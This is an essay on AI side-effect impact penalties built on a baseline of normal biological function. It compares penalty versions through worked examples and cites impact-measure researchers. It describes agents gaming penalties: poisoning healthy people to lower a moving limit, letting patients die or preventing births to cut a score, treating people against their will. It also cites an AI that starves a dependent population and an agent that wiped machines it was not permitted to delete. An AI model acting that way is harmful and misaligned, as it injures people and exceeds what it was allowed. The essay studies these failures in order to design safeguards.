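However, basing the default on a person's goals doesn't rule out excessive demands. McMahan describes the pity people felt for Michael Jackson during his troubles, as though anything short of perfect bliss were a deprivation for a star. If a star's default were 1, anyone who denied him a luxury would harm him, which a default was supposed to prevent. Goals can also be too modest. If Gita has stopped hoping to recover and wants only what she has, then by this standard a doctor who withholds a cure doesn't harm her. An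 agent could also appear less harmful by persuading people to want less.

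## Normal functioning as the baseline of an impact penalty

A standard based on physiology has an advantage for an impact penalty, because the designer can't ask everyone the agent might affect about their preferences. Nobody seems to have published a penalty based on normal functioning. The one developed here uses Boorse's lower limit of normal function.

### Two versions of the penalty

For each person $h$ and each function $f$ of that person's body, let $e_{hf}(s)$ be how efficiently the part works in state $s$, and let $\ell_{hf}$ be the lower limit for the person's reference class. The shortfall is the distance below the limit:

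$$D_{hf}(s) = \max\big(0,\; \ell_{hf} - e_{hf}(s)\big)$$

In version A, the agent pays for every shortfall, whatever caused it:

$$P_A(s) = \sum_h \sum_f D_{hf}(s)$$

In version B, the agent pays only for shortfalls beyond those that would have occurred without it. The state without it is $s'$:

$$P_B(s; s') = \sum_h \sum_f \max\big(0,\; D_{hf}(s) - D_{hf}(s')\big)$$

As in other impact penalties, the designer multiplies the result by a scale $\beta$ and subtracts it from the task reward at each step.

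Suppose an agent spills a solvent that lowers three women's kidney scores by 10 points each. The lower limit is 70.

| | Score before | Score after | Shortfall before | Shortfall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 66 | 56 | 4 | 14 |
| Beth | 74 | 64 | 0 | 6 |
| Carla | 140 | 130 | 0 | 0 |

The agent's penalty is 20 points in version A and 16 in version B. The difference is the 4 points Anna was already missing. Carla lost as much as the others, but her loss adds nothing to the penalty in either version because she is still above the limit.

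Version B gives no credit for improvements. If it did, the formula would be $P_A(s) - P_A(s')$. With the inaction baseline, the agent can't change $P_A(s')$, so it would behave exactly as in version A. Ignoring improvements also prevents the agent from making up for damaging Beth's kidneys by curing Anna's.

Version A needs a rule for counting people who have died. If the sum covers only living people, the agent can remove Anna's shortfall by letting her die. If the dead count as having no function, her death adds 70 points a step to the penalty for her kidneys alone. But then every birth adds someone who will eventually die, so the agent can reduce the penalty by preventing births. Version B avoids both problems when the same people are born and die in $s$ and $s'$.

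Adding up shortfalls also treats a one-point loss for each of 70 people as equal to the complete loss of one person's kidneys. Beckers and colleagues point out that decision theorists have long debated how to combine different people's utilities, and that the same difficulty applies to harms. *boundaries for formalizing an mvp morality* reports another rule from the AI safety researcher Davidad, who imagines an AI "night watchman" that scores the world by its worst-off citizen, counting violations of people's boundaries and any lack of basic natural resources. This rule protects whoever is worst off, but once one person is 14 points short, the agent can push everyone else down to the same level without worsening the score.

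### The four test cases

The sushi belt causes little trouble when the customer is healthy, because missing one lunch doesn't push any part of a healthy body below its limit. The agent gains nothing by taking the dish, but it also incurs no penalty if taking the dish is convenient. If the customer has high blood pressure and the dish is salty enough to do damage, version A gives the agent a reason to take it away. Version B with the inaction baseline doesn't, because the customer eats the dish in that baseline too.

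A vase has no biological function, so the agent incurs no penalty for breaking one. If the short path earns 10 points and the detour 9, it takes the short path and breaks the vase. It does leave a rescued vase off the belt, because it gains nothing by putting it back. It would also leave a rescued sleeping child off the belt, although both versions do cover the child. The child is better off than in the baseline, and version B does not penalize that.

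If the wind threatens only a vase, the open-door example has the same result as the vase example. Suppose instead that the cold air would make a frail man in the hall ill, that his illness counts for −5 points, and that closing the door counts for −1. In version A, the agent closes the door because it would otherwise lose points for the illness. In version B, as in the original vase example, it closes the door with the inaction baseline but not with the stepwise one.

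Version A does best at the red light. It penalizes the agent if the pedestrian ends up injured, whatever would have happened by default, so the agent brakes. Under version B, the agent's behaviour depends on the baseline and on who set the car in motion.

| Case | Version A | Version B, inaction | Version B, stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Leaves the dish, unless the meal would do damage | Leaves the dish | Leaves the dish |
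| Vase in the way | Breaks it | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| Rescued vase | Leaves it safe | Leaves it safe | Leaves it safe |
| Open door, vase in the hall | Leaves the door open | Leaves the door open | Leaves the door open |
| Open door, frail man in the hall | Closes the door | Closes the door | Leaves the door open |
| Red light, agent set the car moving | Brakes | Brakes | Drives through |
| Red light, agent took over a moving car | Brakes | Drives through | Drives through |

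Version A gets the last three cases right because it compares people with a standard instead of with another course of events. Marklund and colleagues observe that researchers who study side effects use a baseline to measure impact and constrain behaviour, not to judge how well things have gone. The limit of normal function is a standard for judging how well things have gone, so it can show that Anna's kidneys are weak but not whether the agent weakened them.

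### Paying for illnesses the agent did not cause

Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for a parcel and operates under version A with a scale of 1. With 50 steps left, it passes Anna, whose shortfall deducts 4 points from its score at each step. It could treat her in 5 steps and avoid losing 4 × 45 = 180 points, but then it would be too late to deliver the parcel. It treats her, even if she has refused. For the same reason, it would try to reverse a vasectomy or hide someone's contraceptive pills.

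Lowering the scale doesn't solve the problem. The robot delivers the parcel only if the 180-point penalty, multiplied by the scale, is less than its reward of 10, which requires a scale below about 0.056. At that scale, it would also cause an injury as severe and long-lasting as Anna's illness in order to deliver a parcel. Version A penalizes failing to cure someone as much as making someone ill, so no scale can allow the first and discourage the second.

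Restoring a function may not help the patient. Dussault (2018), in *Welfare, Health, and the Moral Considerability of Nonsentient Biological Entities*, gives the example of a honeybee, which typically dies after using her sting, so a bee with a defective sting may live longer. Similarly, a salmon that fails to swim upriver to spawn may avoid the decline and death that usually follow. If a designer extended version A to animals, the agent would have a reason to repair both defects.

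Davidad's proposal goes to the other extreme. He wants a standard that keeps people safe without containing all human values, and under it the AI would prevent violations of the boundary between a person and their surroundings. The AI would protect people from violence and pandemics, but probably not from cancer, which develops inside that boundary. In a discussion titled *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, a critic objects that surgeons rightly cross their patients' boundaries. The reply is that there is no conflict if the patient has consented. A consent rule would also stop the delivery robot from treating Anna against her will, but it would add information about what she wants to a penalty that was supposed to work without it.

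### The baseline in version B

In version B, Anna's illness appears in both $s$ and $s'$, so the robot ignores it and delivers the parcel. But normal functioning doesn't determine $s'$, so the designer has to choose it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* also penalizes only harmful effects and needs a separate baseline, for which it uses stepwise inaction.

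The critic of boundaries describes a case in which the penalty depends on the baseline. An AI system automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining the machines that keep them alive. Under the stepwise baseline, the system gets no penalty for stopping, because that is what it would do by default. Under the inaction baseline, it is penalized for every death, because people would have kept their skills if the system had never acted. A baseline of usual conduct also penalizes it for every death, since the system usually does the maintenance.

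Marklund and colleagues mention another candidate baseline, from the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, for agents that can hand any decision to a human. It compares the agent with one that always hands decisions over. This would work for the car at the red light if a competent driver were on board. It would fail in the automated economy once people had lost their skills, because handing decisions over would then lead to famine too.

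### A limit that falls with the population

An agent can lower a limit that depends on the average for people now alive, as with the drug that weakened every woman's kidneys. Suppose 95 of a town's 100 people have a kidney score of 100 and the other five have a score of 60. The average is 98, and the limit is set 30 points below that, at 68. Each of the five is 8 points short, so the total shortfall is 40.

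| Event | Healthy people's score | Sick people's score | Moving limit | Total shortfall, moving limit | Total shortfall, limit frozen at 68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | 68 | 40 | 40 |
| Healthy people lose 10 points | 90 | 60 | 58.5 | 0 | 40 |
| Everyone loses 40 points | 60 | 20 | 28 | 40 | 1,000 |

In version A with a moving limit, the agent can eliminate its penalty by slightly poisoning the 95 healthy people. The five sick people are no better, but they now count as normal. If the agent takes 40 points from everyone, the total doesn't change, so the agent gets no extra penalty in either version.

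Freezing the limit at today's figure removes this loophole but brings back the main fault of the starting-state baseline. Suppose children spend more time reading over the next twenty years and their distance vision declines. An agent operating under version A with a frozen limit would have a reason to take away their books. Similar behaviour appeared in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a simulated environment for studying side effects in which some patterns stay still and others keep changing at random. Penalizing the agent for departures from the initial configuration led it to do more damage to the changing patterns, because it destroyed new ones to bring the grid closer to its original state.

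A frozen limit can also become too low. If medicine raises the average score to 130, an agent could lower everyone's score to 68 without incurring a penalty.

Boorse's reference class includes the species' history. If it covers 1,000 generations of equal size, lowering one generation's average by 40 points lowers the overall average by only 0.04 points. This makes the baseline hard to manipulate, but it also makes it practically a fixed limit over an agent's working life. In addition, nobody measured kidney function in most of those generations.

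Version B allows the better solution of calculating the limit from the people in the baseline state $s'$. When everyone loses 40 points, the limit stays at 68 and the agent's penalty is 960. If children's eyesight would have declined without the agent, the limit declines too, and the agent leaves their books alone. This works with the inaction baseline but not with the stepwise baseline. There, an agent that takes one point from everyone at each of 40 steps gets a penalty of only 5 per step, or 200 in total, because each loss lowers the limit for the next step.

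### Functions of vases, databases and ecosystems

The agent would spare the vase if the penalty also covered the functions of objects. People do talk about things being good or bad for objects. Dussault discusses the examples of oil being good for tractors and viruses being bad for operating systems. Animal ethicists use such examples to argue against the view that plants have interests. They argue that if wheat has an interest in water because water helps it function, then a tractor has an interest in oil. In their view, both interests are really the farmer's.

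Defenders of plants usually reply that a tractor's functions derive from its users' purposes, whereas an organism's do not. If they are right, a designer who extends the penalty to objects has to decide whose purposes set the standard for normal functioning. Most owners use a vase to hold flowers, but a potter may have made it to test how it shatters. A hospital wants its database to keep every record, while a former patient may want it to erase one.

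Even a clear purpose may not be enough to determine whether destroying something is harmful. The three virtual machines that OpenAI's agent wiped were presumably in working order, but so were the three its user had told it to delete. A penalty for destroying working machines would be the same for all six, even though the user had given permission to delete only three.

Institutions have several purposes. People want a court to settle disputes both quickly and fairly. Suppose an agent doubles the number of rulings by shortening the hearings. Whether the court functions better depends on how much we value speed compared with care. An average of other courts wouldn't settle this, because it would show only what is usual.

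Ecosystems are harder to classify because nobody designed them. Some environmental philosophers think ecosystems have functions of their own and can be healthy or unhealthy. Dussault is sympathetic to this view and argues that health, unlike welfare, doesn't require feelings. But Boorse's definition is difficult to apply to a marsh, because a marsh doesn't reproduce and there is no obvious class of marshes with the same design to average over. An agent that drains a marsh may protect a village from malaria and leave migrating birds without a place to rest. We could call the marsh damaged, but we would still have to decide whether the damage matters for the sake of the marsh, the birds or the villagers.

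### Whether a useful penalty can do without values

The argument for leaving values out of an impact penalty is that the penalty is a safeguard in case designers describe those values wrongly. If the penalty relies on the same description as the task reward, both are likely to fail at the same time.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said that an impact measure probably can't be both value-agnostic and useful, and credited Shah with the point. The host, Daniel Filan, had asked how a measure without values could distinguish a butterfly that happens to change next year's weather from an agent that deliberately steers a hurricane into a city.

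Krakovna also mentioned an example from Armstrong in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if it was ordinary water, but the owner may mind if it was special. A functional penalty covers only some of the cases where the owner minds. It would apply if the bucket held a patient's medicine, because the loss would affect the patient's body, but not if it held water from a holy spring.

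Krakovna didn't think it very important to keep human values out of the impact measure. Designers could include human preferences in how the measure describes the world or in how it weights different options. Krakovna was unsure whether this would be any easier than teaching an agent human values in general. One possible advantage is that people could inspect the impact part of the reward separately from the rest.

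Other researchers try to cover many possible values instead of choosing between them. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) models an agent that learns its true objective only after a delay, and shows that until then the agent should keep its ability to complete a wide range of plausible objectives. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility to any scoring function and adjusts the penalty's scale while the agent runs, with formal guarantees on the rate of violations. A designer could use kidney function as one of the scores, but the method doesn't determine what to score.

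Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that reachability and attainable utility measure what the agent can do, when the concern is what people can do. They define a person's power as

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}$$

where $C_h^g(s)$ is the probability that person $h$ would attain goal $g$, with less credit for goals that take longer. They recommend $\zeta = 2$, which favours reliable options. Someone who can be sure of attaining whichever of eight goals they choose has $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of power. If an injury leaves only four of those goals within reach, the person has 2 bits. With a 50% chance at each of the eight, the person has only $\log_2(8 \times 0.25) = 1$ bit.

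This measure covers stolen money and broken vases as well as weak kidneys. It requires neither a reference class nor knowledge of what anyone actually wants. But one of its axioms is that only the probabilities matter, not which goals they belong to. Losing the ability to visit one's children therefore counts the same as losing the ability to stack tins in a certain order, if both are on the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving that list from what language models have learned about human goals. This avoids collecting information about each individual but still relies on information about what people care about.

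### Pigeons, pedestrians and semantic structure

In the comments on Vika's post about baselines, Armstrong argued that the red light example shows the need for more "semantic structure", meaning information about what things are as well as which states can follow which. For example, it is bad if a pedestrian dies but fine if a pigeon flies off the road. Vika replied that the deviation measure already distinguishes the two, because hitting the pedestrian eliminates more options.

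Koen Holtman, another AI researcher, doubted that this could work in general. Suppose an agent has to choose between driving over one person, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. People have definite views about how these compare, and Holtman asked whether a designer could capture those views by adjusting constants in a formula about lost options.

Turner answered that impact measures are meant to stop AI systems from seizing power and to prevent unwanted side effects. Turner thought the first was possible without semantic structure. Designers could also make a lot of progress on the second without it, in Turner's view, but would eventually need it because some side effects depend on values and others are too remote to change the agent's own options much, such as a vase breaking on the other side of the planet. Vika agreed that designers were unlikely to manage entirely without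 semantic structure, but hoped that agents could learn it by observing the world.

Holtman replied that such methods contain more human knowledge than they seem to. When an agent's owner presses a button to report a bad result, the owner sends only one bit, but that bit depends on everything the owner knows about what matters. Even a rule against changing the real world too much relies on all that people have already built into that world.

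A functional penalty provides some semantic structure without asking users for it. It treats the pedestrian's injury as damage and the pigeon's flight as normal behaviour for a pigeon. It also handles Turner's remote effects, provided that the agent can predict them, because a shortfall in functioning counts wherever the person is. It doesn't answer Holtman's question, because biology can show that a dead pigeon and a dead cat have both lost all their functions, but not how many pigeons are worth one cat.

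### What each kind of standard leaves out

A naturalist penalty can miss serious losses even when nobody's property or privacy is at stake. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, represent what a person can do and be as

$$\vec{b} = f(\vec{x};\, \vec{s}, \vec{c})$$

where $\vec{x}$ is the person's resources, $\vec{s}$ the conditions of their society, $\vec{c}$ their own characteristics, and $f$ the way they use what they have. A two-storey house gives safe shelter to someone with strong legs, but may stop doing so as they grow weaker. Suppose an agent saves an elderly woman money by moving her to a third-floor flat without a lift. Every part of her body works as well as before, so the agent pays nothing in version A or B. In London and Heidari's model, she has lost the ability to go out.

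Their model can detect this because they define functioning differently from Boorse. They follow the capability approach, developed by Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges how well people live by what they are able to do and be. For them, a functioning is something a person may have reason to value. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) stresses that the approach doesn't derive its norms from human nature, and that Nussbaum bases her version on human dignity. A designer who adopts the capability approach needs a list of valuable functionings, and Heitzig and Potham cite the difficulty of compiling one as a reason for their own method.

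London and Heidari hold that everyone has a claim to function above a threshold in several distinct areas of life, and they deny that all of these areas belong on a single scale. An impact penalty has to be a single number, so a designer would have to combine areas that their theory treats separately. They don't currently intend their model for automated use.

If biology alone defines normal functioning, the penalty can therefore leave out much of what people care about, such as the woman's freedom to go out. But to include what people have reason to value, the designer needs the information that the penalty was meant to do without.

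### Normal functioning in the weights

One reply is that normal functioning was never a good candidate for the baseline and belongs in the deviation measure instead. Lindner and colleagues write a general measure that has room for it:

$$d(s; s') = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s') - V_x(s)\big)$$

Each $x$ is a source of value, $V_x$ is how much of it a state contains, $w_x$ is its weight, and $f$ determines how differences count. A designer could let each $x$ be one function of one person's body and choose an $f$ that counts only losses. The baseline $s'$ would still be inaction or careful conduct.

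Lindner and colleagues' own example shows why this could help. An AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose one reaction produces 10 tonnes of waste, 8 of them toxic, and another produces 30 tonnes of oxygen. The system chooses the first because it releases less. If the penalty instead depends on damage to people's bodies, the system is penalised for the toxic waste but not for the oxygen, so it chooses the second. Toxicologists can supply most of the information this penalty requires, and no one has to ask the people living nearby whether they value their health.

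This measure also avoids two faults of the earlier versions. It has no lower limit, so the agent can't gain by shifting the limit, and it counts Carla's loss as well as Beth's. If 95 healthy people lose 10 points each, the total loss is 950. But without a limit, the measure no longer uses normality in the statistical sense. Instead, it uses physiology to identify what each part is for and which changes make that part work worse.

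A vasectomy that the patient wants is less of a problem for an impact penalty than for a definition of harm. The agent receives a penalty for the lost function, but the reward for doing what the patient asked can outweigh it.

But the weights can't fix a bad baseline. With the stepwise baseline, the agent still leaves the door open on the frail man, because the difference is zero and multiplying it by any weight still gives zero.

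The designer also has to set the weights. Suppose the plant can produce either a waste product that leaves 200 people slightly deaf or one that leaves three people infertile. Thorell's method of comparing life expectancies would give slight deafness almost no weight, and it has no common scale for survival and reproduction. Weighting all functions equally would also be a choice, and it would make the deafness count as far worse than the infertility if each case of deafness were even a twentieth of a complete loss of function.

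Krakovna suggests that an agent could learn such weights by observing how people have arranged the world. This might give the vase a weight, since people tend to keep vases away from table edges. The weights would then come from what people value rather than from physiology, but they could still be useful. Krakovna's point about inspection applies to them. If a designer publishes a weight of 2 for hearing and 50 for fertility, the plant's neighbours can read the figures and object.
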